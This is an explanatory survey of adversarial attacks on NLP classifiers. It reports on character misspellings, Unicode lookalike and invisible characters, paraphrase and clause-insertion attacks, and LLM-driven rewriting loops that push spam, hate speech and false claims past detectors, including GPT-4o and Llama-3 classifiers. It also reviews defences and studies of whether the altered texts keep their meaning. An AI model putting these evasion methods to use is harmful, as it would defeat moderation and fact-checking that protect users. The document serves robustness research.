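A word-level classifier stores one vector for each word in its dictionary and a single "unknown" vector for everything else. A misspelling nearly always gets the "unknown" vector, because there are about 8 billion (26⁷) strings of seven letters and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words.

BERT's tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar word into pieces. It takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with what remains. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of a review that reads "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Misspelling "beautiful" as "beuatiful" changes the label from positive to negative. The table shows what happens to the word. The sub-word splits are illustrative, since the exact pieces depend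 on the vocabulary.

| Spelling | Input to a word-level classifier | Input to a sub-word classifier |
|---|---|---|
| beautiful | beautiful | beautiful |
| beuatiful | unknown | be + ua + ti + ful |
| beautful | unknown | beau + t + ful |

During training, the classifier learned to associate the vector for "beautiful" with praise. The pieces of the altered word also have vectors, but the classifier learned these from other words that contain the same pieces. Its layers could in principle combine the pieces into the right meaning, but the pieces rarely appeared together in the training texts.

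Pruthi and colleagues found that sub-word classifiers are more vulnerable to misspellings than word-level ones, even though splitting a misspelled word into pieces preserves more of it than replacing it with "unknown". A word-level classifier treats every misspelling of "beautiful" as "unknown", so the attacker has in effect one try per word. Dropping, swapping or adding a letter inside "beautiful" gives more than 200 different strings, and a sub-word or character-level classifier may respond differently to each.

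Researchers tested every permitted character edit to each short film review until one changed the label. They did not edit the first or last letter of a word, stop words, or words of fewer than four letters. A single edit per review lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, which is worse than chance. When the attacker could only swap letters, accuracy fell only to 64.1%.

### DeepWordBug

Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug attack changes a word such as "computer" by swapping two neighbouring letters ("comptuer"), replacing a letter with a random one ("computnr"), deleting a letter ("compter") or inserting one ("comnputer").

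It needs class probabilities to choose the words. One option, the "unknown" score, is the same measure that PWWS later used as its saliency. The attack also has scores designed for recurrent networks, which read a text from one end to the other. With F for the classifier's score and x₁ to x_n for the words,

head score of x_i = F(x₁ … x_i) − F(x₁ … x_{i−1})

tail score of x_i = F(x_i … x_n) − F(x_{i+1} … x_n)

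combined score = head score + λ × tail score

where λ sets the weight of the tail score. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the tail score of "favorite" compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant" alone.

DeepWordBug then misspells the highest-scoring words until it has used a fixed number of edits. It doesn't test the edits or stop when the label changes. This saves queries but damages the text more than necessary. The main experiments allowed 30 edits per text. AG News items average 41 words, so an attack that replaces one letter per word can misspell about three quarters of an item. These are the accuracies for news and for restaurant reviews with two classes:

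| Dataset | Classifier | Before | Random choice | "Unknown" score | Tail score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | recurrent, reads words | 90.5% | 89.3% | 36.1% | 21.3% | 24.8% |
| AG News | convolutional, reads characters | 90.0% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| Yelp | recurrent, reads words | 95.9% | 95.4% | 37.8% | 34.5% | 46.2% |
| Yelp | convolutional, reads characters | 95.3% | 91.2% | 42.8% | 71.9% | 71.1% |

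The best scores bring the classifiers' accuracy close to or below chance, which is 25% on AG News and 50% on Yelp. The random baseline is harder to believe. If 30 words in a 41-word item had really become "unknown", accuracy should have fallen by more than a point, so the baseline column may understate the damage that random misspellings do.

The misspelled texts also fooled other recurrent networks, lowering their accuracy from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. TextFooler's synonyms transferred much less well, probably because any word-level classifier turns a misspelling into "unknown", whereas the effect of a synonym depends on what each classifier has learned about it.

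The "unknown" token isn't always neutral, though. In a set of emails that Gao and colleagues used, 70% of the "unknown" tokens occurred in spam. Misspelling words therefore made harmless emails look like spam more easily than it made spam look harmless. It did sometimes work on spam, and in one spam email, changes that included "nwes" for "news" and "thuosands" for "thousands" lowered the spam score from 1.00 to 0.14.

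### TextBugger

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, test each edit before keeping it. Their attack has five options for a word such as "foolish":

- insert a space ("f oolish")
- delete an inner letter ("folish")
- swap two neighbouring inner letters ("fooilsh")
- replace a letter with a lookalike or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish", with a zero)
- replace the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe ("silly")

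The last option makes TextBugger only partly a character attack. Its score-based version first submits each sentence to the classifier separately. It drops any sentence whose label differs from that of the full text and starts with the one most strongly associated with the correct class. It ranks the words in that sentence by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does. For each word, it tries all five edits and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class. The attack succeeds if the label changes while the text's similarity to the original, measured by the sentence encoder, stays above 0.8. The white-box version ranks words by gradient instead.

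Li, Ji and colleagues attacked ten sentiment systems, most of them commercial services. The table gives success rates on IMDB for five of these systems, before and after a spelling checker corrected the altered texts. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every case.

| System | TextBugger | Words changed | DeepWordBug | TextBugger, corrected | DeepWordBug, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
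| Google | 70.1% | 1.9% | 43.6% | 22.2% | 15.9% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 8.6% | 34.5% | 27.1% | 12.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 5.7% | 56.3% | 32.2% | 15.9% |
| Amazon AWS | 100% | 1.2% | 68.1% | 20.8% | 9.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 85.4% | 5.0% | 67.0% | 21.1% | 13.6% |

The texts average 216 words, so 1.2% is two or three words. These results apply to the services as they were in 2018, and the companies replied that they would fix the problem in the next version.

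Human readers recruited on a crowdsourcing site correctly classified 94.9% of the altered film reviews and online comments, against 95.5% of the unaltered ones. They also marked suspicious words and found 30.1% of the attack's edits. Inserted spaces were the easiest to notice, followed by lookalike characters (mostly a zero in place of an "o"), and whole-word replacements were the hardest.

### Lookalike and invisible characters

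A lookalike character can be nearly impossible to spot or very obvious. Roth and colleagues point out that this depends on the font and on the replacement, which may be an accented letter or a pair of letters such as "cl" for "d".

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes many lookalikes. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" usually appear identical on screen but have different numbers, and the tokenizer works with the numbers. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) built attacks from such differences, using lookalikes, invisible characters, codes that control the direction of the text and codes that delete a neighbouring character on screen.

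*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applies this method to fact-checking systems and explains that it mainly disrupts tokenization. The affected words become "unknown" or break into the wrong pieces. An evolutionary search places the characters using only the classifier's scores. It often placed them in names and main verbs, the words a factual claim depends on.

Attackers were using invisible characters before researchers tested them on classifiers. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes a phishing campaign, found in late 2018, in which attackers put zero-width characters inside malicious web addresses to get past Microsoft's filters. The paper lists 24 characters that an attacker could use this way.

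When an attack changes characters in ways readers can't see, the text looks the same to them, so the usual dispute over whether the altered text keeps its meaning doesn't arise. These attacks also need a different safeguard, because a person checking the text by eye would find nothing wrong.

### AdvChar

A more recent attack, AdvChar, targets classifiers that explain their decisions. In *Attacking interpretable NLP systems*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues (2025) assume that the system shows how much each word contributed to the label. The attacker ranks the words by these contributions instead of by deletion scores.

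AdvChar first replaces a character in the most important word with a lookalike that is unfamiliar to the classifier. If the label doesn't change, it keeps the edit and moves to the next most important word. It stops when the label changes, or ends without success if the edits have changed the words' order of importance too much. This limit keeps the explanation close to the original, so someone inspecting it is less likely to notice the attack.

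They tested seven classifiers built on GPT-2, BERT, DistilBERT, Electra, CANINE, FNet and XLM-R. The explanations came from three standard methods, SHAP, saliency maps and LIME. These are the averages over the seven classifiers:

| Dataset | Explanation | Success rate | Characters changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SHAP | 64.7% | 1.9 | 21 |
| | saliency maps | 73.4% | 2.1 | 61 |
| | LIME | 69.6% | 1.7 | 18 |
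| AG News | SHAP | 53.3% | 3.7 | 41 |
| | saliency maps | 69.0% | 2.1 | 259 |
| | LIME | 74.6% | 1.8 | 34 |
| Yahoo! Answers | SHAP | 49.6% | 3.9 | 46 |
| | saliency maps | 63.9% | 2.6 | 293 |
| | LIME | 78.3% | 2.1 | 40 |

The paper's claim that two changed characters are enough on average fits most of these rows, but the attack with SHAP needed nearly four on the two topic datasets. The paper reports success rates instead of after-attack accuracy. BERT was 95% accurate on AG News, and the attack with LIME succeeded on 76% of the items, which would leave an accuracy of about 23%.

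The low query counts depend on the explanations. LIME and SHAP usually work by running the classifier on many altered copies of a text. If the service runs these copies itself, the attacker gets the ranking with almost no queries of their own.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues also ran TextBugger on the same classifiers, which provides the news results missing from the original TextBugger paper. On AG News, its success rate ranged from 40% against GPT-2 to 73% against BERT. TextBugger had a higher success rate than AdvChar in 18 of their 63 comparisons, although they write that AdvChar consistently outperforms it. AdvChar's clearer advantage is that it makes far smaller changes. TextBugger changed about 50 characters per news item against BERT.

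CANINE reads characters directly instead of using a tokenizer, but AdvChar with LIME still succeeded against it on 79% of news items. Pruthi and colleagues also found that reading characters does not in itself protect a model. All seven models date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about classifiers built on the large language models of 2025 and 2026.

### Correcting the spelling first

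The obvious reply is to run a spelling corrector before the classifier. Gao and colleagues tried this on a news classifier with an accuracy of 88.5%, using an off-the-shelf autocorrector:

| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | After autocorrection |
|---|---|---|
| one letter inserted | 12.3% | 82.1% |
| two letters swapped | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| one letter replaced | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| one letter deleted | 14.1% | 62.4% |
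| two letters replaced | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| two letters deleted | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Spelling correction undid most of the damage from one inserted letter, but two deletions left too little of the word to correct. However, the more letters an attacker deletes, the harder the text also becomes for people to read.

In the TextBugger tests, a context-aware spelling checker reduced attack success rates on IMDB to between 21% and 32%. It corrected fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, because the new words are spelled correctly. An attacker who expects a spelling checker can use more whole-word replacements.

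Both tests corrected texts that an attack had already produced. A determined attacker would search for misspellings that survive correction. Pruthi and colleagues allowed for this when they built a word recogniser to run before the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore have the same representation, so swapping inner letters has almost no effect. A recurrent network then uses the surrounding words to predict the intended word.

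With the recogniser, BERT's accuracy was 88.3% against one swapped letter, 81.1% against one dropped letter and 78.0% against one added letter. When the attacker could choose among these edits, accuracy was 75%, compared with 45.8% without the recogniser and 90.3% without an attack. Adversarial training, which adds misspelled examples to the training data, did worse, with accuracy of 69.2% against a swapped letter, 63.6% against a dropped letter and 50.0% against an added letter.

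They also found that a recogniser that corrects more words does not always make the classifier safer. What also matters is how many different outputs an attacker can get from it, which they measure as

sensitivity = average over texts of (distinct outputs ÷ misspelled versions tried)

If a word recogniser turns 200 misspellings of a review into only ten different outputs, its sensitivity is 0.05, and the attacker has ten inputs to try on the classifier instead of 200. A larger vocabulary helps the recogniser restore rare words, but it can also give the attacker more outputs to choose from.

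Unicode tricks should be easier to undo than misspellings, because a program can delete invisible characters and convert Cyrillic lookalikes to Latin letters without guessing which word the writer meant. Boucher and colleagues recommend this kind of input cleaning. But the rules can't be the same for every text, because some emoji contain invisible joining characters, and Arabic and Hebrew sometimes need direction codes.

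Abdukhamidov and colleagues also recommend cleaning the input, but they tested only training. Briefly training GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on SST-2 texts with random adversarial symbols reduced AdvChar's success rate from 62–79% to about 25%.

### Chosen typos and ordinary ones

Natural text also contains misspellings. In the texts from the TextBugger reader study, 34.5% of all errors existed before the attack. A detector that treated every unfamiliar string as an attack would therefore flag text from many honest writers.

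Some edits look more like honest typing errors than others. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising who wrote a text, describes two kinds of character attack: human-like ones, such as misspellings, and non-human-like ones, such as lookalike letters. "Acheive" is a common mistake, but nobody types a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word by accident. DeepWordBug's random letters fall between the two, since a person could type "computnr" but probably wouldn't.

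An attacker's errors differ from ordinary typos more in where they occur than in their form. A careless typist is as likely to misspell "restaurant" as "terrible", but an attacker concentrates errors on the few words that determine the label. Li, Ji and colleagues compared the white-box version of TextBugger with a baseline that modified 10% of the words at random. On IMDB, the random changes fooled the classifiers on 0.8% to 2.7% of reviews, while TextBugger fooled them on 87% to 95% and changed fewer words. It mostly changed words such as "awful", "worst" and "terrible".

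## Rewriting whole sentences and using large language models

Attacks that change words or characters leave the structure of a sentence mostly intact. An attacker might also disguise a sentence by moving a clause to the front, turning a statement into a question or adding a remark in the middle. Automating these changes is harder because the program has to write grammatical text instead of replacing a single word.

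### Paraphrasing to fit a template

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) presents SCPN, a network that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure. The structure comes from a parse, a tree that divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. The top two levels of the tree form a template. For "She drove home", the template is a sentence made up of a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

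Training SCPN required millions of sentence pairs with the same meaning but different structures. The researchers took them from a collection of more than 50 million back-translations. A translation system had produced these by translating the Czech half of a Czech-English collection into English, which gave a second English version of each sentence. A parser labelled the structure of both versions, and SCPN learned to produce one version given the other version and the target parse.

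To use SCPN, an attacker supplies a sentence and a template. One network expands the template into a full parse, and another uses the sentence and the parse to write the paraphrase word by word. Given "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes", SCPN can produce "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief". With a template that didn't suit the sentence, it produced "look at the time the thief comes", which means something else.

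Two filters remove SCPN's worst paraphrases. A paraphrase must share enough word sequences with the original (a score of at least 0.5) and have a similar sentence vector (at least 0.7). Readers rated 100 of the filtered pairs and judged 62% to be grammatical paraphrases, 19% ungrammatical paraphrases and 18% not paraphrases. Plain back-translation did about equally well, with 65%, 17% and 18%, but 28.7% of its outputs kept the template of the original. SCPN offers more variety, although only about half of its outputs matched the requested template exactly.

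SCPN writes paraphrases from ten templates, without searching for ones that fool the classifier. A text counts as broken if the classifier labels the original correctly but mislabels at least one paraphrase. Against a recurrent network, SCPN broke many more film-review sentences than ten back-translations did, and Iyyer and colleagues report that it also produced far more valid adversarial examples. This way of counting is generous, because the mislabelled paraphrase may be one that lost the original meaning. If 18% of paraphrases lose the meaning, independently of one another, a set of ten has an 86% chance of containing at least one that does.

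### Adding clauses

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *AdvExpander*, keep every word of the original and insert modifiers. In one of their examples, "most people" becomes "most people whom I interviewed". The attack is score-based and works as follows:

1. It parses the text and uses handwritten rules to find phrases that can take an adverb phrase, a prepositional phrase, an apposition or a clause. It skips any type of modifier that the phrase already has.
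2. It makes trial insertions and keeps the places where they most lower the probability of the correct class, up to five per film review.
3. At each place, a generative model turns a list of random numbers into a modifier for the phrase. A small extra network learns from the classifier's replies which numbers give damaging modifiers. The generative model itself stays fixed, so that its output remains grammatical.
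4. The attack keeps the five most damaging texts and continues to the next place until the label changes. If several versions succeed, it returns the one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2.

The paper gives a limit of 400 queries per IMDB review. A batch of texts seems to count as one query, because extending five texts for 80 steps to make a single insertion already takes 400 submissions.

AdvExpander reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 92.0% to 16.4%, while TextFooler reduced it to 14.3% and BERT-Attack to 12.1%. AdvExpander's successful attacks lengthened the reviews from 257 to 291 words on average. Length alone didn't cause the errors, since BERT labelled 87.9% of naturally longer reviews correctly.

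The insertions exploit different weaknesses from the substitutions. When Shao and colleagues counted a review as misclassified if either AdvExpander or BERT-Attack fooled BERT, accuracy fell to 7.2%. They also attacked a convolutional classifier whose training guarantees some robustness to word substitution. TextFooler left it with 10.0% accuracy, compared with 0.4% for an ordinary convolutional network. AdvExpander left the specially trained classifier with 6.6% and the ordinary one with 10.9%, so the training gave no protection against insertions.

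Human readers assigned the correct label to 84.5% of the expanded reviews and 88.0% of the originals. A clause such as "whom I interviewed" narrows a statement without affecting whether a review is favourable, but it could change the correct answer in a fact-checking task.

### Measuring change without counting words

The perturbation rate depends on matching each word in the new text to one in the old. It is too high for the paraphrase of the burglar sentence, which has no word in the same position as the original even though "when the time comes" has only moved. The rate is too low for AdvExpander, which can add a new condition without replacing any of the original words.

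Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. It handles added clauses better, but it counts a moved clause twice, as a deletion and an insertion.

Researchers compare the meaning of the rewritten text with that of the original. Some use the similarity of sentence vectors, as SCPN does. BERTScore compares the vectors of individual words, matching each word with the most similar word in the other text, regardless of position. Others ask a language model or human readers whether the two texts make the same claim. None of these checks has a natural threshold, and a score can stay high after a small change that reverses the meaning.

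Some evaluations still reward overlap with the original text, which puts attacks that rewrite whole sentences at a disadvantage. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) uses a score that multiplies three numbers: whether the label changed, the similarity of meaning and the similarity of characters. If two successful texts both score 0.8 for meaning, one with a character similarity of 0.9 gets 0.72, while a freer paraphrase with a character similarity of 0.5 gets 0.40.

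### How a large language model writes an attack

Many word-level attacks produce texts that are neither valid nor natural, so Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used large language models to write better ones. These models can paraphrase on request, so the attacker no longer has to train a network such as SCPN.

In a typical attack, the attacker asks a large language model to rewrite the text without changing its meaning, then submits the result to the victim classifier. A separate check compares the new text with the original. If the classifier's label hasn't changed or the check fails, the attacker tells the model and asks for another version.

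The method suits tight query limits because the model can propose good changes before the classifier returns any output. Przybyła and colleagues allow 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites accept between 10 and 100 posts a day. BERT-Attack would use all 50 queries to rank the words of a long news article before replacing any.

The TREPAT paper reports that a language model's rewrites seldom work well as they are, because they change much more than necessary. Its attack splits each rewrite into separate edits. In one example, a model turns "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" into "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". This gives three edits: "surge in" for "rise of", "has caused" for "is resulting in" and "unease" for "discontent". Many word-substitution attacks cannot make the first two edits because those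 edits span several words.

TREPAT tries the edits singly and in combination, keeping the five versions that most reduce the victim classifier's score for the correct class. If it runs out of edits, it asks the language model to rephrase the best version so far. In tests on detectors of propaganda, false claims, rumours and highly partisan news, it reportedly beat BERT-Attack and similar attacks under the query limit, especially on long articles.

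*Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models* (Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues, 2025) combines changes at the sentence, word and character levels. A language model first paraphrases the text, then alters the words that most affect the classifier's prediction by using a synonym, misspelling the word or inserting a neutral word next to it. On single-sentence and full-length reviews, the method increased the deception of sentiment classifiers by 29% to 85% over the best methods it was compared with, and preserved the meaning about as well. If these are relative gains, a 29% gain could mean a rise in the success rate from 10% to 13% or from 70% to 90%.

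### Attacks that use the victim's own reasoning

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) attacks large language models that classify text from an instruction alone, without training on labelled examples. The attacker sees only the predicted label.

The main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, uses language models in four roles. The first generates a likely explanation for the victim classifier's label. The second turns that explanation into instructions for this particular text, the third rewrites the text according to those instructions, and the fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the attempt fails, the attack revises the explanation and the instructions, for up to eight rounds of feedback. Another version, Static Deceptor, requires less computation because it omits the explanation and uses the same instructions each time.

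The attacks targeted GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024. The four tasks were detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, and the goal was always to get harmful text past the classifier. The table gives success rates on five datasets, two of them for spam. In the last column, GPT-4o writes the text and Llama-3 classifies it.

| Dataset | GPT-4o against itself: dynamic | static | Llama-3 against itself: dynamic | static | GPT-4o against Llama-3: dynamic |
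|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 53.1% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% | 60.9% |

The two baselines were PromptAttack and CombinedAttack. PromptAttack asks a language model to make fixed kinds of changes, such as typos, synonyms or an undirected paraphrase, and succeeded on at most 1.2% of the texts. CombinedAttack is a prompt injection, which adds instructions to the text in the hope that the victim model will obey them. It succeeded on 38% to 100% of texts against Llama-3 but on no more than 6% against GPT-4o, and a simple check by a language model caught every injection. The comparison included no word-substitution attack.

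The dynamic attack cost $0.07 per text with GPT-4o, and the static one cost about $0.015. Each text needed at most about ten queries to the victim classifier, whereas genetic searches use thousands.

The success rates depend heavily on the similarity check. Llama-3 misclassified its own rewrites of every fake news item when it also judged the similarity, but the success rate was 60.9% when GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and judged their similarity. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama-3 gave high similarity ratings to many static rewrites of spam that contained only fragments of the original message. They recommend GPT-4o for the check.

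Even with a better judge, some of the attacks' successes are doubtful. Rewriting made hateful and toxic comments milder, often replaced links and phone numbers in spam with placeholders, and added invented scenarios to some fake news items. A message that loses the link it was meant to advertise may no longer be spam, in which case the classifier's new answer is correct.

### Ten attempts against a fact-checking system

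*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, April 2026) tests a similar loop on four fact-checkers with several components. These systems look for evidence about a claim and then judge it true or false. The attacker sees only the verdict and has ten queries per claim.

One GPT-4o agent rewrites the claim. After a failed attempt, another agent uses the earlier attempts and their results to improve the first agent's instructions. A rewrite must have a sentence-vector similarity of at least 0.61 and a BERTScore of at least 0.77. GPT-4o must also judge that the core claim is unchanged, and a smaller model must judge that the text reads well.

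The experiment used 500 claims by politicians. For each system, the baseline column in the table gives the best result from CLARE, TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug.

| System | Accuracy before | Best baseline | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, improved instructions | The same after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar | 86.2% | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
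| Verifact, with GPT-4o-mini | 82.4% | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ICL, with Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.2% | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| ClaimBuster, an older system | 61.0% | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

All columns except the accuracies give attack success rates. If Sonar's 20.0% is a share of the claims it had judged correctly, its accuracy fell from 86% to 69%. The attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 and took 45 to 90 seconds per claim.

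The baselines were at a serious disadvantage, as Bethany and colleagues partly acknowledge. They need class probabilities, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so they attacked a RoBERTa classifier and passed the results to the fact-checkers. They also had only ten queries, too few for TextFooler to rank the words in a claim of about 100 characters. The gap therefore doesn't show how well these attacks would do with the access they were designed for. The version with fixed instructions is a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of the feedback, which added two to ten percentage points.

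Another explanation for the 97% against ClaimBuster is that the researchers counted it as an error when the system replied that it had too little information about a claim. ClaimBuster looks for matching words and often gave this reply to reworded claims, so the figure includes cases where it gave no wrong verdict.

Successful rewrites contained more hedges, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Hedging can change the correct label. For example, if a politician falsely claims that a tax cut created 10,000 jobs, the claim that it potentially created them is weaker and harder to call false. Three annotators helped set the similarity thresholds on 200 other pairs, but nobody rated the attack's rewrites. GPT-4o both wrote the rewrites and judged whether they kept the original claim, and it may tend to accept its own paraphrases.

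The last column of the table shows the effect of a defence in which GPT-4o simplified each adversarial claim before it reached the fact-checker. This cut the attacks' success rates by 40% to 65%. The attacker didn't know about the simplifier, so an attack designed to withstand simplification might do better.

### Large language models as victims

A classifier built on a large language model can still be vulnerable to the older attacks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TF-Attack*, tested these attacks on a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, which has about 60 times as many parameters as standard BERT. The model reached 97% accuracy on IMDB without an attack, but TextFooler succeeded on 83.3% of the reviews and BERT-Attack on 84.2%. On AG News, their success rates were 73.2% and 76.6%.

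Jin and colleagues' 2019 results imply TextFooler success rates against BERT of 85% on IMDB and 87% on AG News. The larger model may therefore be somewhat more robust on news, but was hardly better on film reviews. The two experiments used different thresholds and test texts, so small differences between their results mean little.

Attacking a large model takes much longer than attacking a smaller one. BERT-Attack took 1,126 seconds per IMDB review against LLaMA and 29 against BERT, because it submits many versions of each review and the larger model processes each one more slowly.

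Attacking a small classifier and reusing the resulting texts on a large model would save this time, but few of the texts fooled the large models. Of the examples that BERT-Attack made against BERT, 8.7% fooled LLaMA and 12.6% fooled ChatGPT. Examples made against LLaMA did not transfer much better, with 16.2% fooling ChatGPT. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that the models rely on different words, so an attack changes words that matter mainly to the classifier it was made for.

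Their own attack has ChatGPT sort the words of a text into five levels of importance. It then replaces the words of one level together, which reduced the time against LLaMA to 123 seconds. It also adds typos, meaningless handles such as "@kjdjq2", and other changes. The share of texts made against BERT that fooled LLaMA rose to about 50%, and the share that fooled ChatGPT rose to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from the typos and handles, which don't depend on any one classifier.

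Texts written by a large model transferred to smaller classifiers much more often. In Sultana and colleagues' test, the successful dynamic rewrites fooled other classifiers, including BERT-type models, 68% to 100% of the time, with the 100% rate occurring for hate speech. This could mean that the attack found a weakness common to all these models. The rate would also be high if many of the rewritten comments were no longer hateful, because the classifiers would then be correct to label them as not hateful.

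The experiments show that an attack's success against BERT does not reliably predict its success against a larger model, even when the larger model is vulnerable to a fresh attack. Neither study shows how well the strongest models of 2026 classify adversarial text.

### Diffusion models

Most language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion model instead learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise, so it can restore a heavily corrupted text over many steps. It can use the words on both sides of a gap and revise the whole text, which might help an attacker who wants to keep part of the original.

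There is little evidence yet that this works better. In their survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found only four published papers on diffusion-based attacks against text systems and large language models, compared with 18 on image classifiers. They describe diffusion-based attacks on language models as much less developed than other attacks on them. They also list three defences that use diffusion to clean a text classifier's input.

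### A perturbation or a new text

A text that a language model has completely rewritten can still meet the formal definition of an adversarial example, because the definition's constraints need not specify how much the two texts overlap. But the rewrite could also be seen as a new text in the model's own style, and this affects how to interpret a classifier's error. The classifier may fail because an attacker found a weak point near a particular text, or because it handles a whole style of writing badly.

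Some of these attacks clearly produce perturbations in the usual sense. AdvExpander keeps all the original words. TREPAT splits up the language model's rewrite and discards any single edit that would affect more than a third of the text.

The rewritten political claims are closer to new texts. They had 28% to 54% more characters than the originals, and their reading level rose from about eighth grade to college, with scores on a standard reading-ease scale falling from 64 to between 40 and 43. A language model's paraphrase also tends to make a text more predictable, and the claims' perplexity fell from 207 to between 73 and 111. Substituting words tends to make a text less predictable, and the word-level attacks CLARE and TextFooler both raised the perplexity of news items.

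These changes could come from how the model tends to write or from the search, which keeps only the rewrites that fool the victim. ClaimBuster provides a rough control because almost any rewrite fooled it. Its successful rewrites are therefore close to an ordinary sample of what GPT-4o wrote for this task. They had a reading-ease score of 43 and a perplexity of 111, so most of the change in style appeared with hardly any selection. The claims that fooled the other three systems were even longer, by 16 to 27 characters, which suggests that the search favoured extra wording. The instructions also asked for an attack, so the sample doesn't show how GPT-4o paraphrases without that instruction.

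The rewrites still shared some text with their originals. Those that fooled ICL averaged 159 characters and were about 86 edits away from their originals, so at least 73 characters matched in order on average. That is about 70% of the length of an average original, although any two English sentences share some letters by chance.

If an error depends on the exact wording of an adversarial text, paraphrasing the text should usually remove it. When Sultana and colleagues paraphrased their rewrites, this restored the correct label for 14% to 40% of the spam and for no more than 10% of the hateful, toxic or false texts. Most of the errors therefore remained after the wording changed. The result is hard to interpret for hate speech, because a paraphrasing model may soften the text further. For spam, it suggests that the victim classifier was responding to something broader than individual words,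 either the new style or the missing links.

The objection is therefore largely right about free rewriting by a large model, but wrong about attacks that use the model to make small edits. For a classifier trained on people's own writing, a free rewrite is both an attempt to change the label and text from an unfamiliar source. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to have the same model paraphrase the same texts without trying to fool the classifier, then compare the error rates.

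## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

An attack exposes a classifier error only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Most attacks rely on similarity scores and other automatic tests to keep the label correct. Researchers later showed the altered texts to human readers, who gave poor ratings to many that had passed these tests.

### Broken constraints

Morris and colleagues distinguish four kinds of constraint, which cover meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and whether a text looks suspicious. They give an example of a violation of each kind. They made up the overlap example and took the other three from TextFooler's attack on a BERT classifier trained on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews.

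| Constraint | Original | Altered text that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" | "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" |
| Grammar | "A grating, emaciated flick" | "A grates, lanky flick" |
| Overlap | "a summer's day" | "a 5umm3r's day", with other misspellings |
| Non-suspicion | "Great character interaction" | "Gargantuan character interaction" |

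In the first example, BERT's label changed from positive to negative. A reader might agree with the new label, since "baffling" and "sappy" are negative words.

To find out how common such violations are, Morris and colleagues asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, to rate texts altered by TextFooler (from IMDB, Yelp and MR) and by the genetic attack (from IMDB). For each pairing of attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier and collected ten ratings per text. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

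Morris and colleagues required an average score of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler did better because it also compares sentence encodings. The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program, found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by the genetic attack. Some were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 altered texts, wrong verb forms such as "i can't compares" rose from 25 to 328, and uses of "a" before a plural rose from 20 to 294.

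In the last test, workers read a mixture of original and altered MR reviews and judged which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They correctly identified 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly marked 19% of the originals as altered.

### Why TextFooler's developers reported better ratings

TextFooler's developers had published a much more favourable evaluation of 100 altered MR reviews. Their judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time. They also rated the altered reviews 4.01 out of 5 for grammar, against 4.22 for the originals, and gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MR rating of 3.37 that Morris and colleagues obtained is equivalent to 0.59 on that scale.

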